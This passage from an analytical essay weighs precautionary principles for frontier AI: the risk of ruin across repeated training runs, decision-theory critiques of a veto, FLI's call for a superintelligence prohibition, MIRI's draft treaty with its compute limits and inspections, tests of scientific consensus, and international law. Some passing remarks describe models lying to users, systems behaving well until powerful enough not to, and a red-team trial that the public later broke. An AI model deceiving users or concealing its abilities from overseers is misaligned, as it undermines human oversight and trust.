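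Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look badly dated as examples of potential catastrophe. Taleb and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply and compared it to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. The arithmetic partly supports them. If the annual risk of ruin is 0.1%, the chance of getting through twelve years unharmed is 99%, so twelve quiet years are weak evidence against a risk of that size. But people would also see twelve quiet years if there were no risk at all. Their argument therefore depends heavily on being right about which technologies threaten the whole system, and experience will be slow to correct a mistake.

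### Which AI decisions are repeated?

Developers train frontier models repeatedly, so the risk accumulates. If each unguarded run carried a 0.1% chance of ruin and ten developers each carried out one a month, the chance of ruin would be about 11% in the first year and would pass 50% within six years. A regulator who allows one run because 0.1% is a small risk has the same reason to allow the next, so many small risks, each accepted separately, can add up to one that nobody would have accepted.

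But the formula assumes that the risk is the same for every run. Suppose safety research halves the risk after each run, starting from 0.1%. The total chance of ruin would then never exceed 0.2% over any number of runs. Ruin becomes certain in the long run only if the sum of the risks grows without limit. The long-run danger therefore depends on whether safety improves faster than the models become more dangerous. If each new model is harder to control than the last, the table understates the risk.

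The formula also assumes that the risk of each run is independent of the others. Suppose instead that 0.1% is the chance that a particular training method is fatally flawed, and that a flawed method would cause disaster the first time anyone used it. Then a thousand runs using that method would together carry a risk of only 0.1%, because surviving the first would show that the method was safe. Real training falls somewhere between these cases. Developers reuse methods, so a run without disaster gives them some evidence about the next one, but they also build more capable systems, and control over a weaker model is limited evidence of control over a stronger one.

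The first attempt to build superintelligence may not be repeatable, since a failure could prevent any further attempts and a success could change who makes later decisions. The ruin argument is therefore strongest against a standing policy of approving increasingly powerful models, and weaker against a single run that would teach developers how to make the next ones safe.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

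A person can share the attitude behind maximin and still count good outcomes. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that rational people may give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities would justify. In one simple version, a cautious person squares the probability of doing better than the worst case. The guarded run has a 99.99% chance of avoiding disaster. Squaring this gives 99.98%, so disaster gets a weight of 0.02% instead of 0.01%, and the expected loss doubles to $1.6 trillion. The run still passes by $0.1 trillion. Someone more cautious might cube the probability, raising the weighted loss to $2.4 trillion and stopping the run.

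Buchak then argues that when a decision affects people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, and so take a risk on their behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. She applies this rule to climate policy and the people of the next two centuries or so. Like Jonas's wager argument, the rule suits frontier AI because the people at risk have not consented, but it still lets large enough benefits count. It requires a limit on how cautious a reasonable person can be, and in the example the decision depends on whether that limit is nearer the square or the cube.

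In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than unknown probabilities do. If she is right, the case for caution about AI would hold even if researchers agreed on the probabilities.

### Is a precautionary decision rule consistent?

Martin Peterson, who formulated the veto on any non-zero probability of disaster, does not think precaution can work as a decision rule. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) offers two proofs that such a rule conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Peterson still allowed precaution other roles, such as shifting the burden of proof.

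One proof concerns a rule based only on the total likelihood of a "fatal" outcome, Peterson's term for any outcome beyond some level of badness. Suppose two training methods are equally likely to end in a fatal outcome. A fatal outcome from the first would probably be a permanent collapse with some survivors, and one from the second would probably be extinction. Under the rule, the methods are equally good. But Peterson also requires that, other things being equal, a worse outcome should be less likely, which favours the first method. A defender of the rule can avoid the contradiction by dropping the claim that the two methods are equally good, and little of the case for a veto depends on that claim.

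The other proof is more serious. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four conditions, which in plain words are:

- Precaution. If one option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and neither likelihood is negligible, choose the other option.
- Trade-offs. Some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a fatal outcome can be exactly offset by making a better ordinary outcome more likely.
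- Dominance. Never prefer an option to one that turns out at least as well whatever happens.
- Ordering. The decision-maker can rank any two options, and the rankings are consistent, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four conditions. To see how they conflict, suppose a regulator accepts an extra 0.01% chance of extinction for a large enough benefit, then makes the same exchange nine more times. Each exchange looks acceptable, so by consistent ranking the final option is at least as good as the original. But it is also about 0.1 percentage points more dangerous, and the precaution condition may forbid an increase of that size.

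A defender of a categorical veto should reject the trade-off condition, because dominance is hard to give up and a regulator with inconsistent rankings could keep switching between options. Boyer-Kassem argues that anyone who accepts precaution has already rejected trade-offs, since precaution singles out fatal outcomes because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them. He also objects that Peterson's version considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. A repair procedure at a leaking nuclear plant might kill the crew in several scenarios that are individually unlikely but jointly probable, and Peterson's rule could still recommend it. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, replies that scenarios with the same results should count as one, which removes the problem in that case but does not settle the dispute over trade-offs.

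Stefánsson weakens the trade-off condition, requiring benefits to at least make up for the extra danger rather than exactly offset it, and shows that the conflict persists. His example of a trade-off that people already accept is AI research. Most people who know of the catastrophic risks still support it, he writes, because it promises fewer road deaths and better medical diagnoses. A defender of the veto can answer that supporting research on self-driving cars does not mean accepting a risk of extinction from a frontier model. But this answer commits the defender to refusing every non-negligible increase in that risk, however great the benefits. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to deserve serious discussion. The commitment is less implausible for a veto limited to extinction than for one covering every grave environmental harm, but it is still a large one.

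A rule that ignores catastrophic risks below some threshold would avoid inconsistent rankings. But Stefánsson shows that, given similar assumptions, a planner using this rule could not judge policies one at a time and would have to evaluate everything together. An AI regulator, for example, could approve many runs because each fell below the threshold and still end up with a total risk above it.

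Some defenders hoped to avoid these results by pointing out that people often cannot compare likelihoods, or the value of lives with the value of money. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, undermines much of this reply. He lets some likelihoods and values remain incomparable, drops the dominance and ordering conditions, and weakens the trade-off condition. Precaution contradicts even the weakened condition, which requires only that, for at least one pair of options, choosing the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is acceptable. Stewart mentions AI among the hard cases, asking whether slowing research would help prevent extinction or delay better lives for millions.

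With the condition this weak, the contradiction follows almost immediately, because precaution forbids exactly the choice that the condition allows. The result does not refute a strict veto, because supporters of the veto already deny that any such choice is acceptable. But it shows that they cannot make a single exception without changing the rule, and that appealing to uncertainty or incomparable values will not help them.

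Stewart also describes a rule for people who want some trade-offs. It first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Among those, it selects the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose experts can say only that the guarded run's chance of causing extinction lies between 0.001% and 0.1%. Training is the better option at the low end and not training is better at the high end, so both survive the first step. The lowest expected value is −$6.3 trillion for training and zero for not training, so the rule forbids the run. If further research established that the chance of extinction was below 0.021%, the rule would allow the run.

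## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe

The veto became a mass political demand in October 2025 with the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on extreme risks from new technologies. The statement's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in".

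The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). FLI's latest count is 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of which came through the campaign group Ekō. The list shows that the worry crosses party lines, but it is weak evidence of scientific opinion because members of the public can sign too.

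FLI also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's Max Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, since the 95% could include people who want only modest regulation or have no opinion.

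The signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" the two conditions hold, so the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. In March 2026, a coalition that includes the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders repeated the demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for consensus that superintelligence *can* be developed safely, while FLI's signatories call for consensus that it *will* be. The FLI version is harder to satisfy because scientists might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that companies in a hurry would use it.

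### A draft agreement between the United States and China

FLI's two conditions do not specify how governments would enforce a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents a full draft treaty. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025, a summary in May 2026 and a conference version in July 2026, all with the same numerical limits.

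Member states would promise not to develop superintelligence or allow work that brings it materially closer. The enforceable limits apply to computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
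| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses. They set them below the level at which they expect danger, to leave a margin for better training methods.

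People could keep using existing models, and developers could keep building specialised systems. An expert agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could also authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including some above the cap. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the agency. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto the agency's decisions.

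### How inspectors would check compliance

The agency would track new AI chips from the factory onwards, because inspectors cannot see an algorithm from outside a building. Frontier training needs thousands of these specialised chips, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come from a single supplier, ASML.

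It would also have to find the chips already in use. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities and give the agency a register of them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt almost all private owners. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to reach the 10²⁴ cap, so cheating on small unmonitored clusters would be slow.

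For runs between the two limits, inspectors from both countries would review the code and data at the training site and approve the run in writing. The agency could examine the model during training and pause the run if its abilities looked worrying. If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to close.

The United States or China could ask for a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. But the Executive Council must approve these inspections by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries continue to spy on each other's AI programmes and by protecting whistleblowers.

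Counting chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would in three years match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A later analysis by MIRI suggested that the computation needed to match existing models might fall by a factor as high as 60 each year, in which case a run at the cap would exceed that level within a year.

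The draft therefore restricts research on chips, more efficient training of general-purpose models, and training across scattered sites. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, and governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower programmes. This is the weakest part of the verification scheme because a new algorithm is easier to hide than a data centre, which needs a great deal of electricity. The drafters accept that covert state projects could defeat the agreement. They provide for sanctions against open defiance and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

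### Why the line comes before superintelligence

The drafters would rather limit models by what they can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. If the only limit were a ban on training superintelligence, developers would learn that they had broken it only after training the model.

In the running example, suppose developers plan a thousand runs, each worth $2 trillion, and exactly one of them would produce a superintelligence with a 10% chance of causing extinction. A regulator who knew which one could forbid it, giving up $2 trillion to avoid an expected loss of $800 trillion. Without that knowledge, the runs look identical, each with a 0.01% chance of causing extinction. A regulator who weighs gains against losses would then approve all of them, including the dangerous one, because $2 trillion exceeds the expected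 loss of $0.8 trillion per run. A veto would stop the dangerous run, but also the 999 harmless ones.

With these figures, not knowing which run would be dangerous does not by itself justify stopping early. But a test that reliably identified it would be worth $798 trillion to the weighing regulator, and supporters of a halt want time to develop that kind of knowledge.

Proponents also argue that a later stop would be harder to enforce. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which requires far more intrusive surveillance. A model that can do AI research might find algorithms efficient enough to make limits on hardware useless. Meanwhile, companies keep installing chips that inspectors would have to find. These points are persuasive even to someone who doubts that the next training run is dangerous,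 because they concern whether stopping will still be possible in a few years.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists can vouch for its safety puts the burden of proof on those who want to build it. In high-risk industries, manufacturers must already demonstrate that their risks stay below an acceptable level, and *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes extending this practice to advanced AI.

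*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds a legal argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to resume its case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry reasoned that the party causing a threat of irreversible damage may hold most of the information about it and so should have to prove safety. The paper concludes that regulators should not let AI products onto the market until their developers fully understand the possible harms, including any existential threat.

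Weeramantry's reasoning applies better to the sale of a finished model than to a ban on training, because France knew things about its tests that New Zealand could not find out. Before a training run, the developer, like the regulator, does not know what the model will be able to do. At that stage, the better argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it gives the developer an incentive to investigate.

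FLI's first condition, scientific consensus, also changes who has to meet the burden of proof. In September 2026, FLI's president, Aguirre (2026), asked in *Statement* that every country adopt licences under which AI companies must guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before developing it and again before releasing it. A company could earn such a licence with evidence about its own system, but it cannot produce a scientific consensus alone. Under FLI's condition, a careful developer with excellent evidence would have to wait until the rest of the field was convinced.

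The requirement for public buy-in would keep the prohibition in place if most people did not want superintelligence, even if every expert considered it safe. This condition addresses the complaint, central to Jonas's wager argument, that developers stake the lives of people who never agreed to the bet. But FLI does not specify how much support would be enough or whose support would count, and a poll of Americans would not establish the consent of the other 96% of humanity.

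### A veto with an exit

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed FLI's statement, said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Russell is right that the prohibition differs from a permanent veto, but it works like one while it lasts. The conditions for lifting it do not let a developer gain permission by offering larger benefits. Large benefits might win public support, but they could not make up for a missing consensus on safety.

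Some proposals set no condition for ending a ban on superintelligence. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no condition for lifting the ban. A separate pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, with no scientific finding required.

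Philosophers also use the word "ban" loosely. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred look for ways to win support for a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research, but they count temporary moratoria as bans and say that reliable alignment or control would be much better than a blanket prohibition.

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest four possible conditions for lifting the restrictions:

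- a field of alignment research with a record of success over several years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown safe leave the details open, so governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Those conditions would extend the ban well beyond the threat of extinction that justified it.

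The drafters also rely on weighing to defend the ban. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate governments, and advise leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. With the example's figures, a 10% risk means an expected loss of $800 trillion, four hundred times the $2 trillion benefit, so the weighted rule would forbid the run, as the categorical rule would. The rules would give different answers only if the risk were hundreds of times smaller.

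### What counts as superintelligence?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, but concedes that superintelligence has no agreed definition. The main proposals do not share a definition.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's statement | AI far better than all humans at essentially every cognitive task | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in |
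| MIRI's draft | AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and training above the FLOP limits | Members' agreement that the danger has passed |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Nothing specified |

The first and third definitions differ widely, since a model could match people at a broad range of tasks and remain far worse than the best of them at many others. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that current models already lie to their users. Read literally, the bill could therefore outlaw products that millions of people use, although Casar said that it would not pause all AI and expressed hope for medical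 breakthroughs.

MIRI's definition is closer to what makes superintelligence frightening, but no safe test could establish that a model is able to destroy humanity, so enforcement of its draft agreement hardly depends on the definition. The agreement presumes that any developer exceeding the computing limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. MIRI compares these limits to the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which spared the two sides from arguing over how large a bomb was too large.

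A FLOP limit answers the charge of vagueness well, but it is inaccurate because it prohibits large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones. The draft's technical agency could correct some of these errors by adjusting the limit as methods improve. The public debate still needs a clearer target. Someone who signs FLI's statement might be alarmed to learn that MIRI would enforce it by prohibiting models as large as those companies were already training in 2025.

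Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In Britain, more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords asked the government to support a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

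### Measuring a scientific consensus

A regulator could begin to measure consensus with a survey, but would first have to decide whom to ask. A poll of all AI researchers would include many who have never studied how a system might escape control, while one limited to safety specialists would give great influence to people who chose the field because they were worried. Many of the best-informed people in either group work for the companies that want permission to build superintelligence.

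The regulator would also have to define "safely". Suppose 95% of experts agreed that a particular run had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the regulator accepted this as a consensus on safety. If the risk were just under 1%, the expected loss would be almost $80 trillion, about forty times the run's $2 trillion benefit. The weighted rule would forbid the run even though it had passed the veto's exit test. A prohibition with a loosely worded condition for lifting it can therefore be less cautious than weighing, so its supporters have a strong reason to define that condition numerically.

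Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such a test might work. Finke wants the test to track the real danger and leave no doubt about when it has been met, but finds that these aims usually conflict. For example, a five-year waiting period is easy to verify but has no bearing on safety. Progress in safety research is far more relevant but much harder to establish beyond dispute, especially when companies would spend heavily to satisfy the test and opponents might work to keep the ban in place.

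One option is a council of experts that estimates the risk of catastrophe with and without the ban. Finke expects governments to resist this, because the council might be more or less cautious than they are, or care about different harms. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, like the prize problems in mathematics. The council might ask for proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, or for a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

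A narrower test is easier to apply, but an unsafe system is also more likely to pass it. Finke describes a private trial in which testers attacked a system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them broke it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. If passing the private trial had been the condition for lifting a ban, governments would have lifted it too soon.

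The people who certify safety would also have to understand the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent but that no human has really understood. They propose that decision-makers write down what they do and do not understand, and take tests of whether they can explain the safety argument, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the case against superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares. They designed the tests but have not yet had anyone take them. Such tests would give a certifier grounds to reject the evidence as inadequate if nobody responsible for the decision could pass them.

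Under MIRI's draft, governments make the final decision on whether to relax the restrictions. Fundamental changes need the consent of every Executive Council member, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force even if scientists agreed they were unnecessary. The two governments could also agree to relax them without scientific consensus.

### If nobody can pass the test

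Critics can fairly ask whether anyone could meet the condition for lifting the ban. If nobody can, the ban is permanent, even if its supporters call it conditional. The most convincing evidence that a superintelligence is safe would come from running one, which the ban forbids. Mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but Finke notes that many AI developers treat provably safe systems as unattainable.

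Russell replies that developers themselves admit a significant chance of causing extinction, so requiring adequate safety measures first is not too much to ask. On this view, if they can never supply evidence of safety, that is a reason not to build. The position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that the ban might never end. Supporters would then have to defend permanently losing whatever superintelligence could offer, and they could no longer rely on the comparison with ordinary safety regulation.

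Lifting the prohibition in stages is more promising. Finke suggests raising the computing limit in steps, each with its own condition, so that researchers could study slightly stronger models before deciding on the next increase. MIRI's exceptions for safety evaluations could serve a similar purpose. Under either proposal, a system may still behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, but each step would produce evidence that a complete halt could not.

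Finke recommends an agreement that runs for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members then failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, whereas MIRI would require twelve months. Scher and colleagues object that a five-year pause might be too short to solve alignment.

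The time limit also changes who benefits from a deadlock. Under MIRI's draft, the restrictions continue until the members agree to relax them. Under Finke's, they would presumably lapse after five years unless the members agreed to extend them, so those who still thought superintelligence too dangerous to build would have to persuade the others.

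## Cost-effective precaution in law

A government that wanted to restrict a training run before anyone had proved it dangerous would find more legal support for safeguards than for a permanent ban. The Rio Declaration is not binding, but governments put similar language into binding treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and a 2000 protocol on genetically modified organisms. Courts and regulators have since had to decide what that language requires.

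### The wording of Principle 15

Principle 15 covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so either is enough. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies, so even moderate harm from that model might count as irreversible. Extinction would be both serious and irreversible. The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the level of alarm among AI experts already meets this test. They cite a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied precaution wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A warning from a company's own safety staff would probably meet this low standard.

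The phrase "full scientific certainty" prevents a government from citing disagreement among experts as its reason for delay. Small island states made the same point in the climate talks of 1991, when the evidence on global warming was weaker than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His argument applies well to AI, because there might be no conclusive proof that a system can escape human control until one does.

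Trade law offers a rough guide to how much evidence a government needs. In disputes over hormone-treated beef and asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified and respected scientists. A government could therefore restrict AI without showing that most researchers are worried. But the European Communities still lost the beef case because their studies did not address the specific risk from hormone residues in meat. An AI restriction might fail for the same reason if it rested on general concerns that nobody could connect to the kind of model being restricted.

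Cost-effectiveness analysis starts from a fixed target, such as a level of emissions, and identifies the cheapest way to reach it (Phillips-Robins 2022, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*). Cost-benefit analysis also assesses whether the target is worth reaching. Suppose a government has decided that no training run may carry more than a 0.01% chance of extinction. The developer in the running example can comply by adding the safety measure, which costs $0.3 trillion, or by not training, which gives up $2 trillion. Officials can conclude that the safety measure is the cost-effective choice without putting a value on humanity's survival, although someone must first choose the 0.01% limit.

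The measures in the principle's second sentence are meant to prevent "environmental degradation". Read literally, the sentence does not cover AI, so a lawyer who wants to apply it to a training run needs some other authority.

### Proportionality in European law

The best authority comes from the European Union, where judges have extended precaution well beyond the environment. In the Artegodan case of 2002, drug companies challenged the European Commission's decision to take certain appetite suppressants off the market. The EU's treaty mentioned precaution only under environmental policy, but the court held that it also protects public health and consumer safety, and that authorities must put these interests ahead of economic ones.

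This precedence would help a regulator facing a developer who complained about lost profits. It would help less if the developer promised new cures, since public health would then be at stake on both sides. European precaution allows officials to act on incomplete evidence, but they still need some. The court ruled for the companies and annulled the withdrawal, partly because the experts had changed their criteria for judging the drugs without any new data.

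In 2000 the Commission published a communication on how officials should choose a precautionary measure. They decide how much protection they want and then choose a measure proportionate to it. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but officials should not assume so. They must treat similar cases alike and examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. They must also review the measure as new scientific data arrive, and they may ask the producer to supply the data. The Commission wrote that proportionality "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis", so officials may accept a higher cost to protect health.

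If officials applied this procedure to the example and set the limit at 0.01%, they could not justify banning the run when the safety measure meets the same limit. If they did not know whether the safety measure works, they could stop the run provisionally and require the developer to test it. They would have to let the run proceed if the tests confirmed the 0.01% figure. A provisional measure may stay in place for as long as the evidence is inadequate and the risk looks too high, which can be a long time. In practice it could resemble the conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants, except that officials would have to keep looking for a less burdensome option. World trade rules on food safety similarly let a government act provisionally on insufficient evidence, provided that it seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

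### Is precaution customary law?

Outside Europe, the legal force of precaution depends largely on whether it is part of customary international law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of legal duty. No treaty deals with the threat of extinction from AI. The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024, and it requires parties to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or ban. However, it focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk.

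Lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether precaution is customary international law. Owen McIntyre and Thomas Mosedale argued in 1997 that it already was. In a leading textbook, Philippe Sands and others find enough state practice for "a strong argument" that it is, but leave open what the rule would require in any given case. The Law of the Sea tribunal saw only a "trend" towards custom in 2011. In 2024 it told states that they must apply the precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases, but it was interpreting a treaty on the sea, so the opinion has little bearing on AI.

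A World Trade Organization panel on genetically modified crops observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as customary international law. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution may help in interpreting a treaty but said this does not mean the burden of proof is reversed. The ruling weakens the claim that international law already requires AI developers to prove their systems safe.

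Even if precaution were clearly established as customary international law, little might change. A government could accept that it is legally bound to take precautions and still maintain that an annual audit of its AI companies is enough.

### The right to life

Druzin and colleagues argue that states have a legal duty to regulate the existential threat from AI. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, partly for practical reasons. Human rights bodies can already hear complaints, while it would be hard to find a court with jurisdiction over precaution alone.

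The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, but this prohibition binds states, and private companies develop most frontier models. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on a state's positive duty to protect people from threats that others create. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty even to natural disasters, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for damage abroad caused by activities on its territory. For dangerous activities, the European court expects laws on licensing, operation, security and supervision. Governments may choose the means, and Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form AI regulation should take. The duty they describe is much closer to the weighted rule than to a veto.

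The hardest step is to show that an uncertain threat triggers the duty. In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person before it would fault the police for not acting. Nobody can show that the risk of extinction from AI meets that standard. Druzin and colleagues reply that the law has since broadened. In guidance published in 2019, the UN Human Rights Committee extended the duty to "reasonably foreseeable threats", even those that never cause a death. It also endorsed precaution, though in a passage about the environment.

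Some of the cases they cite offer less support than they seem to. One concerned a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where an expert report had warned of a methane explosion two years before one killed 39 people. The danger was well understood and the authorities ignored it. In another, islanders in the Torres Strait complained that rising seas could make their homes uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The Human Rights Committee considered that distant threat and found that Australia had violated other rights but not the right to life, because there was still time to protect the islanders. Until someone builds superintelligence, a government could likewise argue that there is still time to protect people from it.

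There is also direct authority against applying environmental precaution to AI. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that in general international law the principle's reach "is restricted to the environment", and the Appellate Body said in the beef case that it still awaited authoritative formulation outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues answer that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety already apply precaution to human health, and that the Rio Declaration places human beings at the centre of its concerns. It would be odd for the law to protect people from a pesticide suspected of causing harm but not from an AI system suspected of being able to kill everyone. That is a good reason to write a treaty, but states accepted the health rules one treaty at a time and have not yet accepted one on AI and extinction.

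Together, these authorities give a government good legal grounds for precautionary limits on AI, and they support a duty to investigate and supervise dangerous projects. They do not clearly oblige any government to stop a training run. Enforcement would be weakest in China and the United States, where it matters most. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States ratified it without accepting complaints from individuals. Druzin and colleagues point out that the right to life also binds states under customary international law, but that does not give anyone a court in which to sue them.

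### Precaution without cost-benefit analysis

Critics of AI regulation often appeal to costs and benefits. The law professor John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while its existential risk is speculative, so regulation should wait until officials know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 calls for cost-effective measures, which is a different test from cost-benefit analysis. They also cite the Commission's communication, the precedence given to health in Artegodan, and Sunstein's support for a large margin of safety when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown.

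They are right about the wording, and the principle was written to prevent the waiting that McGinnis advises. But they also argue that no legitimate aim, such as medical research or national defence, could justify AI development if it ended in extinction. They are judging the project by its worst result. States routinely permit activities that carry a small risk to life, and a regulator must decide, before anyone knows the result, how large a risk a given aim can justify. If even the smallest risk of extinction were disproportionate, the right to life would impose a veto, which is far more than the licensing duty in the cases they cite.

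### Putting a number on deep uncertainty

Phillips-Robins agrees that governments neglect catastrophic risks, but he wants US agencies to address them with cost-benefit analysis and rejects the precautionary principle. Supporters of the principle often appeal to deep, or Knightian, uncertainty, but he considers that concept incoherent in practical policymaking.

His argument builds on Friedman's claim that people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. He adds a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. For example, suppose a regulator would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if a training run is safe, and another $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the regulator loses $20 whatever happens.

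Phillips-Robins argues that a policymaker cannot refuse to bet, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. A regulator who weighs costs against benefits and lets the unguarded run proceed is acting as if the risk were below the break-even level of 0.025%, even if no one writes that down. It would be better to state the estimate openly and improve it as evidence arrives. He accepts that people are bad at estimating remote risks, but observes that the same biases affect the intuitions behind the precautionary principle.

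This shows that regulators must choose, but not that they have a usable probability. A regulator could block the run whether they put the risk at 0.03% or 30%, so the decision reveals very little about what they believe. Stewart's rule also shows that a regulator who knows only a range for the risk can choose without picking a single figure. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that the probability and impact of some AI harms are incalculable, and criticises the EU AI Act for sorting systems by risk. Phillips-Robins makes a better case for requiring officials to disclose their assumptions than for trusting the resulting numbers.

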